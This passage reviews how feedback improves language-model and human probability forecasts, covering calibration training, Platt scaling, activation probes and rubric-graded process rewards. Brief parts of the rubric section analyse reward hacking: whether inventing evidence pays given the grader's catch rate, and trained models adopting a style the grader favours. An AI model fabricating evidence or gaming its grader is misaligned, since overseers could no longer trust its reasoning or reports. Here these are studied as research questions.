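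Showing a model a market price gives it a cue, but not the task information about how valid that cue is. Researchers could add this information by telling the model how accurate market prices and its own forecasts were on past questions. The experiment would be easy to run, and its result would be easy to interpret because researchers can measure how much weight the model puts on the price before and after it gets the information.

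### Notes kept before the outcome is known

Tao and colleagues also tested written notes modelled on ForecastCompass, but without feedback from outcomes. They recorded search results for 150 prediction-market questions every two days while the questions were still open. They later replayed these results to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which made a new forecast at each date. In the main version, the model kept notes on the evidence so far, the factors that mattered and how it had been updating its forecasts. It also saw its previous forecast and the reasons for it.

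| What the model saw from earlier dates | Average Brier score | Average change between forecasts | Changes in the same direction as the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, previous forecast and reasons | 0.228 | 4.5 points | 59% |
| Previous forecast and reasons | 0.232 | 4.9 points | 59% |
| Nothing | 0.237 | 8.4 points | 50% |
| All earlier evidence | 0.232 | 5.9 points | 49% |
| Earlier evidence found by keyword search | 0.241 | 7.5 points | 46% |

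Removing all memory made the Brier score worse by 0.010 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.018). But the model got most of the benefit of memory from seeing only its previous forecast and reasons. Adding the notes on evidence and factors improved the score by another 0.004, and the interval for this difference includes zero.

Memory mainly made the forecasts steadier, which in lens-model terms is closer to consistency than to better cue weights. It can also preserve mistakes. Before a decision by Norway's central bank, the notes kept emphasizing weak inflation, and all four models that Tao and colleagues tested lowered their probability of a rate rise while the market's probability went up. The bank then raised rates. Since the notes covered only one unresolved question at a time, the model could not learn from any outcome that its list of factors was wrong.

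### Feedback based on measurements

No study in 2026 seems to have given a model measurements of how well several cues predict an outcome and then tested its forecasts of real events. A few have come close, but they measured the value of something else.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Live-Evo*, measure whether written lessons improve forecasts. Their system retrieves up to five lessons from past questions, turns them into advice for the new question, and forecasts once with the advice and once without it. When the question resolves, the difference between the two scores changes the weight of the lessons:

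new weight = old weight + (score with advice − score without advice),

where a higher score is better. The system is more likely to retrieve lessons with high weights again. For example, advice to study the recent form of both teams gained weight. A lesson that recommended looking up the text of a speech lost weight, because the questions asked about speeches that nobody had given yet.

With GPT-4.1-mini, Live-Evo lowered the Brier score on 500 Prophet Arena questions from 0.19 to 0.14. When Zhang and colleagues kept all the weights fixed, the score was 0.17, so more than half of the improvement depended on adjusting the weights. Stronger models gained much less. GPT-5-mini's score went from 0.16 to 0.15, whereas ForecastCompass improved the same model far more on the same benchmark. The two experiments may have used questions from different weeks, but the contrast is another reason to be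 careful with ForecastCompass's result. On FutureX, Live-Evo's effect ranged from 4.4% better to 1.3% worse across four models.

When the system updates the weights, it gives all the lessons retrieved for a question the same credit or blame based on a single outcome, a weakness familiar from reinforcement learning. If the advice moves a forecast from 60% to 70% and the true probability is 60%, the lessons still gain weight 60% of the time. The system writes a new lesson after a bad forecast and adds it to the memory if it improves the forecast for that same question. This test is weaker still, because a lesson that merely hints at the known result would pass.

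*Self-Evolving Time-Series Forecasting Agents with Episodic Memory and Online Policy Learning* (2026) applies a related idea to numerical series. Once the true value is known, the system compares it with the forecasts of all available tools, and over time it learns to predict which tool will do best. The system gives the model this ranking when the model chooses a tool. These scores are closer to a measured validity because every tool is scored on every case, but they rate forecasting tools, not pieces of evidence.

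Base rates are the simplest measured information to supply. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) tests whether a model uses them by stating a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30% in otherwise identical problems and measuring how much the log-odds of the model's answer rise with the log-odds of the base rate. The slope should be 1. The earlier tests with stated base rates, by Laubrock and by Igoe and colleagues, suggest that a model may not give a base rate the correct weight even when the prompt states it correctly.

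A base rate also applies equally to every question in a set, so it can correct a general lean towards yes or no but doesn't help a model decide which cues to trust. Researchers could test cue validities directly with the benchmark by Igoe and colleagues, which labels every experimental result by its relation to the hypothesis. They could count how often results for the same drug in another cell line, and results for drugs with the same mechanism, pointed to the right answer, then put both figures in the prompt of an untrained model. They could then check whether the model's updates moved closer to the measured strength of each kind of evidence, and compare these updates with those of the model trained on 17,000 outcomes.

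## Feedback about the forecaster's own over- and underconfidence

A forecaster can identify the relevant cues and still give probabilities too far from 50%. In several experiments, calibration feedback reduced this overconfidence in people, though two recent experiments with nearly 1,500 participants found no benefit. Developers of language-model forecasters usually adjust the model's probabilities with a formula fitted to its past forecasts instead of giving the model feedback. With enough resolved questions, the formula can remove most overconfidence, but it cannot improve how the model ranks events by likelihood.

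### Calibration graphs for people

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, had people answer 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and state how likely each answer was to be right. According to *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000), participants received a calibration graph and several scores after each session, and an experimenter discussed these with them for 5 to 10 minutes.

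Calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. One session was probably enough because 200 answers can reveal general overconfidence, and later sessions mostly repeated the same information.

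In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992), participants forecast real football games. They made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Calibration feedback improved calibration, mainly by reducing overconfidence, but did not affect discrimination. A group that received discrimination feedback did not improve on any measure, presumably because the score did not show which teams they had misjudged.

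### An experiment that trained calibration and discrimination separately

Stone and Opel compared calibration feedback with teaching about the subject. In their study, 84 students with no training in art history viewed 100 slides of artworks. For each slide, the students stated the probability that the work came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. Half of the slides were hard, meaning that 30% to 70% of people in an earlier test had chosen the right period.

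The students then spent 45 minutes in one of three groups. In the first, each student received a calibration graph of the 100 judgments and a few minutes of individual advice that emphasized avoiding extreme probabilities where appropriate. The second group heard a 30-minute lecture on the characteristics of each period and practiced on 20 slides. The third group worked on an unrelated task. Afterwards, all the students judged 100 new slides.

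The table shows averages before and after training. Overconfidence is the average probability students gave to the period they thought more likely, minus the percentage they got right. Reliability and resolution are Murphy's terms.

| Slides | Training | Overconfidence (points) | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Calibration feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 | 0.095 → 0.067 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 56% → 58% |
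| Hard | Lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 | 0.094 → 0.090 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 57% → 71% |
| Hard | None | 18.8 → 16.8 | 0.094 → 0.093 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 58% → 60% |
| Easy | Calibration feedback | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.053 → 0.048 | 0.106 → 0.116 | 73% → 75% |
| Easy | Lecture | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.046 → 0.049 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 74% → 81% |
| Easy | None | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.047 → 0.045 | 0.112 → 0.135 | 75% → 79% |

On the hard slides, only calibration feedback reduced overconfidence, and only the lecture improved discrimination. Stone and Opel conclude that calibration and discrimination are separate skills that need separate training.

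The evidence is stronger for the lecture than for the calibration feedback. Compared with the untrained group, the lecture's effect on resolution for hard slides was significant (p < 0.001). The reduction in overconfidence from calibration feedback was barely significant (p = 0.05), and the improvement in reliability was not significant (p = 0.07). The lecture also lowered the Brier score on hard slides more, from 0.287 to 0.233. Calibration feedback lowered it from 0.293 to 0.259, which was not significantly better than the untrained group's change from 0.286 to 0.273.

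Students who received calibration feedback became less overconfident by using 0% and 100% much less often. Most of their later judgments lay between 30% and 70%. They also did this on the easy slides, where they had been only slightly overconfident, and became slightly underconfident there. They seem to have learned to give less extreme probabilities in general rather than to recognize which slides were hard.

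The lecture raised students' accuracy on the easy slides by 7 percentage points, but it raised their average confidence by about 14 points. Stone and Opel suspect that the lecture presented the characteristics of each period too much like fixed rules, so students overestimated how much these would help. In an earlier experiment, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff let people study samples of European and American handwriting without giving them rules, and they became less overconfident as their accuracy rose.

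The lecture provided loose task information. Like ForecastCompass's factor memory, it did not include measurements of how well each factor predicts the outcome. Without those measurements, such a memory could improve a model's discrimination and still make its forecasts too extreme.

### When outcomes work as calibration feedback

People can sometimes discover their overconfidence from outcomes alone. Stone and Opel describe a 1987 experiment in which Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who then learned the right answers became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others stayed overconfident. But in another experiment, outcome feedback on a vocabulary test made people more overconfident. Stone and Opel propose that outcomes reduce overconfidence when they make it obvious that people are doing worse than they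 thought.

The same explanation may account for other conflicting results. Baranski and Petrusic (1994) found that feedback after each trial improved resolution on difficult perceptual tasks but not calibration. In *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, Niu and Harvey (2022) found that learning the actual inflation rates made people less overconfident, and that the improvement lasted after the feedback stopped. Someone who forecasts 6% inflation and learns that it was 2% can see the direction and size of the error, whereas someone who gives an event 80% and learns that it did not happen cannot tell whether the probability was too high, or by how much.

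### Shorter and automated training

Individual sessions with an experimenter are expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper methods. In *Automated calibration training for forecasters* (Stone, Luu and colleagues, 2023), a computer gave people individual feedback on their calibration. Participants predicted baseball games in one experiment and whether players would go bust in a modified version of blackjack in the other. The training lowered their confidence compared with an untrained group, and in the blackjack experiment it also reduced overconfidence and improved overall calibration.

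*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice) tested an app with 153 business students, who made 52 forecasts of college football games over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes with the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration. This estimate comes from matching similar students after the fact, which is weaker evidence than random assignment.

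The Good Judgment Project, which took part in a US government forecasting tournament, also gave some of its forecasters less than an hour of training. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), this training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with untrained forecasters. But it taught people how to reason about probabilities, so the gain does not show whether feedback on their own calibration would have helped. These forecasters also had little overconfidence to correct, about 3 percentage points overall, which training and teamwork together reduced to 1 point.

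The main evidence against simple calibration feedback is *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025). In two experiments, with 610 and 871 participants, people chose which of two cities had the larger population and stated their confidence. People in one group were told after each question whether they were right and after each block of questions what percentage they had answered correctly. A second group also received a score after each question and a report on their overall over- or underconfidence after each block. Neither group's calibration improved.

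The score followed the Practical scoring rule, a variant of the logarithmic score that *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) proposed for training forecasters. The score for a single question depends only on the stated confidence and the outcome, so a person who already received outcome feedback could learn little more from it. The reports after each block did contain new information, but they did not help either.

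Martin and Mandel had far more participants than Stone and Opel, so their null result is hard to attribute to chance. The training sessions that worked in earlier experiments included a graph, advice on what to change and a conversation in which people could ask questions, although the automated training worked without one. Perhaps a number for overall overconfidence is too abstract to act on, while a graph with advice to avoid 0% and 100% is easy to follow. Testing this would require varying the graph, the advice and the conversation separately.

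### A correction fitted to past forecasts

A language model's developers do not need to persuade it to be more cautious. They can leave the model as it is and change the probability after it answers. The most common formula is Platt scaling, which replaces the stated probability p with

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p).

The constant b stretches or shrinks the forecasts. A value below 1 pulls them towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence, and a value above 1 pushes them away. The constant a moves all forecasts up or down and corrects a general lean towards yes or no. Developers choose the two constants that give the lowest logarithmic loss on resolved questions,

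L(a, b) = −Σ [o_i · ln p′_i + (1 − o_i) · ln(1 − p′_i)].

Suppose this gives a = −0.2 and b = 0.6, and the model gives a bill a 90% chance of passing. The log-odds of 90% are ln 9 ≈ 2.20. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.32, subtracting 0.2 leaves 1.12, and converting back to a probability gives 1/(1 + e^−1.12) ≈ 75%. The same correction turns 50% into 45% and 20% into 26%. If bills that the model puts at 90% pass 75% of the time, the correction lowers the average squared error of those forecasts from 0.21 to 0.1875.

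As long as b is positive, the correction keeps the forecasts in the same order. If the model gave a bill that failed a higher probability than a bill that passed, the corrected forecasts still rank them wrongly. AUROC depends only on this order, so it stays the same. Murphy's resolution does not change either, because bills with the same forecast before the correction still have the same forecast afterwards. The formula uses only the model's probability, so it cannot use other evidence to separate two bills that are both at 80%.

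Developers can get around this limit by fitting a separate correction for each topic. Suppose sports events forecast at 80% happen 60% of the time, while economic events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time. Separate corrections would place those sports events below the economic ones, improving the ranking across the whole set by using the topic as a cue. The ranking within sports would stay the same, and each correction would be fitted to fewer resolved questions.

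Igoe and colleagues used Platt scaling to correct models that were overconfident about biology experiments. The AIA Forecaster, the system with several agents and a supervisor, corrects in the opposite direction. Its developers found that language models tended to hedge, so the system pushes their probabilities away from 50%. Because the direction of the error can differ between systems, developers have to measure it.

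The same formula can measure miscalibration in people. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports values of b around 0.29 for novices judging whether blood cells were cancerous. If we ignore the small constant a, cells they rated 90% likely to be cancerous were cancerous only about 65% of the time. One group then practiced with the predictions of an AI system that was 94% accurate but gave cautious probabilities. The group's b rose to 0.55, which means that cells rated 90% were cancerous about 77% of the time. Another group saw the same system's predictions with well-calibrated, and therefore more extreme, probabilities, and its calibration did not improve.

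Discrimination did not improve reliably more in the first group than in the others. The participants, who had received no report on their own calibration, had apparently picked up the system's general caution, much as Stone and Opel's students had followed the advice to avoid extremes.

### Predicting which answers are right

A correction that uses information beyond the stated probability can also improve discrimination. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on past answers from eight models to estimate the chance that a new answer was right. Each training example contained a question, a model's answer, the model's name, and whether the answer was right.

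The predictor had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.890 on Llama3.1-8B's answers to exam questions. Asking a language model for its confidence in the same answers gave an ECE of 0.160 and an AUROC of 0.805. The predictor did better at ranking because its input included the question and the answer.

A model had no special advantage in predicting its own mistakes. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama3-70B would answer a question correctly, and the two did about equally well. When the input also included the answer to be judged, Qwen2.5-72B was better at judging both its own answers and Llama's, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

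That last advantage does not exist in forecasting, since no model can have learned the outcome in advance. The tests covered exam questions, trivia and database queries, so a predictor trained on past forecasts would probably improve discrimination less. The predictor could still learn which kinds of question a model is overconfident about.

### Reading confidence from internal activations

Developers can also estimate confidence from a model's internal activations instead of using its stated probability. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from these activations whether a forecast would turn out right, without changing the forecasting model. They used the free-form news questions of Chandak and colleagues.

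The main model studied, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B trained with RL to forecast. It stated an average confidence of about 50% but was right about 37% of the time. Its confidence was nearly calibrated below 50% and much too high above it. Answers it gave with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those it gave with 75% confidence were right only 44% of the time.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
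|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The probes were better calibrated for all three models. This comparison favors them, because they were trained on thousands of resolved questions while the stated confidences were not corrected. For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe ranked right and wrong answers no better than the stated confidence did, so simply recalibrating the stated confidence might have worked about as well.

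Platt scaling might not have been flexible enough, though. A curve that turns 93% into 70% and 75% into 44% has b ≈ 0.73 and a ≈ −1.04, and it would also turn a stated 30% into 16%, although the model's confidence was nearly right in that range. Isotonic regression, which fits any curve that never falls, can correct the high confidences and leave the low ones unchanged, but it needs more data.

The two GLM models had no special training in forecasting, and their probes also ranked answers better than their stated confidence did. This may be partly because some models had written an answer or a probability in their reasoning, which the probe could pick up. After Sarfati and colleagues removed such cases, the gain in AUROC was still 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149), but it was 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, with an interval that included zero. At least one model therefore represented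 information about its chances of being right that its stated confidence did not reflect.

Sarfati and colleagues compared probes with recalibrated confidence on competition mathematics. For a model already trained to state calibrated confidences, recalibrating those confidences with isotonic regression gave an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143, but the probe ranked the answers better.

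### Showing a model its own scores

Language models can also receive calibration feedback the way people do, by seeing their own record. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 to AI agents one day at a time. The agents forecast the answers to 330 questions, such as who would become Nepal's prime minister, and could revise their forecasts until each question resolved. When a question resolved, they saw the right answer and their score, and a file showed their running average score.

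The score extends the RLCR reward to several possible answers, and an agent that makes no forecast gets 0. If an agent names one answer with probability p and the answer's true chance is c, the expected score is

2cp − p²,

which is negative whenever p is more than twice c. For example, an agent that gives 40% to answers that are right 15% of the time loses 0.04 per question on average. If it halves its probabilities to 20%, it gains 0.02. A persistently negative average is therefore a clear sign of overconfidence, and an agent can fix it without knowing anything more about the news. The same holds for forecasts with several possible answers, because shrinking all the probabilities enough makes the expected score positive as long as some of them were on right answers.

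The agents did not correct their forecasts enough. In one experiment, Goel and colleagues started five agents with the forecasts of the weakest model, whose average score was negative. Four of them improved noticeably, but none reached zero by the end, even though they could see their negative scores. Some of the early losses were final, but 208 of the 330 questions resolved in February or March, which left plenty of time to lower the remaining probabilities. Stronger models that had earned positive scores with their own initial forecasts also failed to reach zero.

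The experiment shows that seeing scores was not enough, but it can't tell us how much the scores helped, because the agents improved while receiving news, outcomes and scores together. In another comparison, agents did worse when they could not write and read notes. The notes contained evidence and earlier reasoning as well as lessons from resolved questions, so the effect of the lessons alone is unclear. Goel and colleagues also observed that notes could lead to overconfident mistakes when agents treated their old explanations and lessons as established facts.

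FutureSim includes no comparison that removes only the scores. A direct test would run the same agent on the same news under four conditions: no feedback, outcomes, outcomes and scores, and a calibration table showing, for example, that its answers at 40% had been right 15% of the time. Stone and Opel's results suggest adding a fifth condition with explicit advice. ForecastCompass's calibration memory contains such advice, but the model wrote it after studying whole cases, so the memory's effect can't be attributed to a calibration report alone.

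Xiao and colleagues tested something similar with factual questions. They showed a language model five similar past questions, with another model's answers and whether each was right, before asking how likely a new answer was to be right. With Qwen3-32B making the estimates, the examples lowered ECE from 0.161 to 0.103 for Llama3.1-8B's answers and from 0.166 to 0.119 for Gemma3-27B's, and also improved AUROC. In the standard setup, without this larger model, the examples hardly changed ECE and slightly lowered AUROC. Some models can evidently use a record of past answers, but because the five questions were similar to the new one, the record contained information about the new question as well as about overconfidence.

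### When a correction fails

A fitted correction is unreliable when it is based on few resolved questions. For the forecaster whose events at 80% happen 65% of the time and whose events at 20% happen 35% of the time, the right value of b is 0.45. The standard error of the estimate is roughly 1.5/√n for n resolved questions. With 25 questions, the 95% interval runs from about −0.15 to 1.04, so the developer cannot be sure that the forecaster is overconfident. With 100 questions, the overconfidence is clear, but the 95% interval for the corrected value of an 80% forecast still runs from 55% to 74%. With 1,000 questions, that interval narrows to between 62% and 68%. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* likewise notes that estimating a person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more trials.

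Even an imprecise correction can improve the forecasts if the miscalibration is large. When two constants are fitted to n questions, estimation error lowers the expected logarithmic score by about 1/n. For the forecaster above, a perfect correction gains 0.061, so a few dozen questions are enough for the fitted correction to improve the score on average. If events at 80% happened 77% of the time and those at 20% happened 23% of the time, a perfect correction would gain only 0.0027, and the developer would need about 370 questions for that gain to offset the estimation error. With fewer, it is safer to leave the forecasts alone or to keep b close to 1.

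Even a correction based on a long record can be wrong on new topics. If a developer fits it on questions of which 30% resolve yes and then applies it where 60% do, a forecast corrected to 30% may need to be about 60%. The probes of Sarfati and colleagues also did worse on unfamiliar sources. For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe's ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.064 on sports news and to 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera, though the stated confidence had a higher ECE on both. A change in difficulty can have the same effect as a change of topic, as with the students whose caution on hard slides made them underconfident on easy ones.

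A developer who replaces the model also has to recheck the correction. If b = 0.6 was right for the old model and the new one is already well calibrated, the old correction turns a justified 90% into 79%. Training on outcomes, a new prompt or a better search tool can also change a model's calibration, so improving the forecaster can make an existing correction harmful.

Corrections that use the content of an answer may transfer better to a new model. The predictor trained by Xiao and colleagues had an ECE of 0.029 on answers by Qwen3-32B, which was not in its training data, compared with 0.073 for Qwen3-32B's own confidence. The predictor transferred less well to a new set of questions, where it needed recalibration on 5% of the new data, roughly 700 answers, to match the calibration of a predictor trained on those questions.

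## Grading the reasoning instead of the outcome

Training on outcomes and fitting a correction both require resolved questions. Process feedback can come the same day as the forecast, because a grader only needs to read what the forecaster searched for, found and concluded. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues used such grades to train DeepForecaster, which had lower Brier scores than several much larger models on two benchmarks. But they did not train the same model on outcomes, so their results cannot show which kind of feedback works better.

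### Lucky and unlucky forecasts

Suppose a bill has a 70% chance of passing. One forecaster checks the committee chair's position and the record of similar bills, and says 70%. Another reads one enthusiastic headline and says 95%. If the bill passes, the careless forecast has a squared error of 0.0025 and the careful one 0.09. If it fails, the careless forecast has an error of 0.90 and the careful one 0.49. The careful forecaster does better on average (0.21 against 0.27), but the careless one gets the better score on 70% of such questions.

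Chai and colleagues looked for this problem in real forecasts. They checked 150 forecasts by frontier agents on 30 live Polymarket questions by hand, looking for reasoning errors such as overstating evidence or changing a probability without enough support. Forecasts with errors picked the right outcome about as often as forecasts without them. They conclude that outcomes cannot reveal errors in the process.

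The check is too coarse to support such a strong conclusion. It counts only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%, so an agent that jumps from 60% to 90% because of a rumor scores the same as one that stays at 60%. The sample is also small. Even if all 150 forecasts were independent and half contained errors, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy would extend about 14 percentage points in each direction, and the forecasts are not independent because they share only 30 outcomes.

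The result also poses a problem for process feedback, because if errors in reasoning really make no difference to accuracy, training a model to avoid them will not improve its forecasts. The argument for process feedback holds only if these errors do harm forecasts, but too slightly to detect from a few outcomes.

### The rubric and the reward

After each line of inquiry, the agent in DeepForecaster records in a notebook its current probabilities and reasons, the evidence, the searches it has done and the questions still open. The software then deletes the raw search results, and the agent continues from the question and the notebook. Each segment of work between notebook entries receives its own grade.

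Another language model, GLM-5.2, grades the segments without knowing the outcomes. It scores three criteria in each of five areas:

- **Search:** whether the queries look for information that could change the forecast, cover the main open points and stop when they bring little new.
- **Evidence:** whether the sources are reliable and concern the right event and dates, and whether the agent counts several reports of the same story only once.
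- **Inference:** whether the agent separates facts from assumptions, considers the main competing scenario and explains how present evidence would lead to the outcome.
- **Probability:** whether the probabilities and any changes to them fit the evidence.
- **History:** whether the notebook keeps the evidence on both sides without inventing or exaggerating anything.

Each criterion gets 0, 1 or 2 points. If x_{d,j} is the score for criterion j in area d, the grade for a segment is

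U = (1/5) Σ_d (x_{d,1} + x_{d,2} + x_{d,3}) / 6,

and the reward is

r = U if the segment contains no fatal error, and r = −1 if it does.

The fatal errors include fabricating facts, distorting the notebook, forecasting the wrong event or date, using a leaked outcome and giving invalid probabilities. A segment that scores 5, 4, 5, 3 and 6, each out of 6, gets a reward of 23/30, or 0.77. If it also cites an endorsement that nobody made, its reward is −1 instead. The penalty is large enough to deter most cheating. If inventing evidence would raise the reward from 0.7 to 0.9 when undetected, it increases the expected reward only if the grader catches it less than about 11% of the time.

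A grader can catch some mistakes without knowing the outcome. In one of the paper's cases, DeepForecaster gave a 98% chance that Airbnb's stock would reach $188 in a certain week, based on a daily high of $189.33. It then found that only prices after the market's creation counted, and eventually lowered its forecast to 45%. The question resolved no, but the 98% forecast was a mistake regardless of what the stock did later, and anyone who read the rules closely could have seen that.

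It is much harder to grade whether a probability should be 65% or 75%, because the agent could support either figure with the kind of anchor the rubric asks for. The rubric is also not a proper scoring rule, so the true probability may not get the highest grade.

Because the grades don't depend on the outcome, GRPO's division by the spread of rewards cannot turn them into an incentive to forecast closer to 0% or 100%, as it can with outcome rewards.

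### When grades can stand in for outcomes

Chai and colleagues prove that grading each segment can reduce noise without changing what the model learns on average. The proof concerns an ideal grade. Let R be the final reward, such as the negative Brier score, and let V_k be its expected value given everything that happened before segment k. The ideal grade for the segment is

r*_k = V_{k+1} − V_k,

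which is the change in the expected final reward over the course of the segment.

For example, suppose a forecaster correctly believes that a bill has a 60% chance of passing, so its expected reward is −0.24. It then learns that the chair supports the bill, which raises the chance to 70% and the expected reward to −0.21. The ideal grade is the difference, +0.03. The actual reward will be either −0.09 or −0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.18, six times the improvement.

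Let z_k be the direction in which training would have to change the model's parameters to make the segment more likely. An update based on the final reward is z_k(R − V_k), and one based on the ideal grade is z_k·r*_k. Their averages are the same, but the second has a lower variance. The difference is

E[‖z_k‖² · Var(R | F_{k+1})],

where F_{k+1} is everything known at the end of the segment. The grade removes the noise from whatever happens afterwards, including the event itself.

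This requires grades that are calibrated to outcomes, meaning they match the change in expected reward. Chai and colleagues describe this as a theoretical target, not a property of their rubric. They also show that imperfect grades still make the update for a segment more accurate if the error they introduce is smaller than the amount by which ideal grades would reduce the update's standard deviation.

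That comparison is for a single update. Grades become less favorable as training continues, because averaging over many questions reduces the noise in outcomes but not a grader's systematic error. If the grader overrates a certain kind of argument by 0.02 in expected reward, outcomes with a standard deviation of 0.18 become more accurate than grades after about 84 comparable questions. Grades are therefore most useful when few questions have resolved or when each kind of argument is rare.

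### What training on grades achieved

Chai and colleagues first trained the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to imitate 4,730 segments from forecasts made with the notebook. They selected the segments without regard to whether the forecasts had turned out right. They then used RL on 680 questions, about a third as many as Afifi and colleagues used for outcome training. None of the 680 questions had resolved when training ended, so the agent could not find the answers online.

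They compared two RL algorithms, GRPO and PPO, which trains a second model to predict the reward. They also ran both without the notebook, using the same rubric to give one grade for the whole forecast. The table shows results for 229 questions from ForecastBench, which draws on prediction markets and time series, and for 126 short-term Polymarket questions. (The Polymarket Brier scores for the single-grade versions follow from their reported difference from the market's score.)

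| Version | ForecastBench, Brier | Polymarket, Brier | Polymarket, right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notebook, untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 | 69.8% |
| No notebook, PPO with a single grade | 0.197 | 0.238 | 65.1% |
| No notebook, GRPO with a single grade | 0.179 | 0.162 | 73.8% |
| Notebook, untrained | – | 0.193 | 71.4% |
| Notebook, after imitation | 0.192 | 0.162 | 77.8% |
| Notebook, after imitation and PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 | 77.0% |
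| Notebook, after imitation and GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 | 77.0% |
| Market prices | – | 0.134 | 81.7% |

PPO with segment grades gave the best model on both sets. Its improvement on ForecastBench, from 0.192 to 0.151, is probably real. If we again assume that two models' squared errors on a question typically differ by 0.2, this improvement is about three standard errors, GRPO's on ForecastBench is slightly more than one, and neither algorithm's improvement on Polymarket reaches one.

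Chai and colleagues credit the segments with making RL effective. That fits the PPO results, since training with a single grade barely changed the ForecastBench score and made the Polymarket score worse. But GRPO gained at least as much with a single grade as with segment grades. The single-grade models also had neither the notebook nor the imitation training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of grading segments separately.

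RL with segment grades seems to have improved the probabilities more than the choice of answer. On Polymarket, the model was on the right side of 50% for 98 questions before PPO and 97 after. On the simplest FutureX questions, where only the answer is scored, its accuracy was 81.1% both before and after.

The trained models were usually right when they were most confident. The PPO model gave 26 of its 126 Polymarket forecasts more than 90% confidence, and all 26 were right. The GRPO model got 27 of 29 right at that level. The untrained model without the notebook got only 77% right when its confidence was above 80%. Still, 26 correct forecasts out of 26 are compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 87%, and the notebook and the imitation training may explain part of the improvement.

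Good grades for each step do not guarantee good calibration. As the GRPO model researched ForecastBench questions, its average confidence rose from 69.8% at its first notebook entry to 74.9% at its last, but its Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.176 to 0.183.

### What the grader believes

A grader that never sees outcomes can correct a forecaster only by the grader's own standards. If both wrongly treat press coverage as a strong sign that a bill will pass, forecasts that rely on it will get high grades however many of those bills fail. With outcome rewards, enough failed bills would eventually lower the weight the forecaster gives press coverage.

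In lens-model terms, process feedback can help a forecaster find better cues (R_e) and apply its policy more consistently (R_s). It can help the forecaster weight those cues to match how they relate to outcomes (G) only to the extent that the grader is right about them. Process feedback resembles task information that an expert supplies from memory rather than from measurement.

A forecaster can still become better than its grader, because it is often easier to spot an unsupported claim than to avoid making one. DeepForecaster scored 0.147 on Polymarket after PPO, compared with 0.174 for GLM-5.2. But GLM-5.2 didn't have the notebook, which alone improved the untrained Qwen model's score by 0.028, about as much as the difference between DeepForecaster and GLM-5.2.

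The grader's rubric also accepts market odds as an anchor for a forecast, which is sound because market prices are clearly informative. In both cases that Chai and colleagues describe in detail, the agent consulted the market price while revising its forecast. In one, it raised its probability that a character in a television episode would say "Leprechaun" from 4% to 94% after learning that a main character was half leprechaun and that the market favored yes. Some of the improvement on Polymarket questions could therefore come from better use of prices.

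Another difficulty is that the grader has access only to what the model writes. Xu and colleagues note that coherent reasoning may not support the conclusion that follows it, which is especially hard to detect before the outcome is known. Training can also change how the model writes more than how it reasons. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment outside forecasting in which GPT-4o-mini's grades for reasoning were part of the reward. The trained model often produced informal, self-questioning text, apparently because the grader treated this style as a sign of careful reasoning. DeepForecaster's reasoning also got longer, by 16% with PPO and 26% with GRPO, although the grader's instructions were not to reward length. The longer reasoning may reflect more careful work, but length alone isn't enough to establish that.

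### Process and outcome in human judgment

Psychologists have compared process accountability, where people expect to justify how they made their judgments, with outcome accountability, where they expect to justify how accurate those judgments were. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which people made judgments from multiple cues. Process accountability led to better judgments in relatively simple tasks, where people could consider each cue separately, but not in more complex tasks, where the meaning of a cue depended on the others.

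*Accountability Systems and Group Norms* gave people a rule for a cue-learning task. People held accountable for their process tended to follow the rule even when they should have departed from it, while those held accountable for outcomes tended to depart from it when they should have followed it. Which kind of accountability worked better depended partly on how good the rule was and how much of the outcome was unpredictable. Rubrics presumably work the same way, so a good one would keep a forecaster from overreacting to bad luck, but a bad one would keep it from learning.

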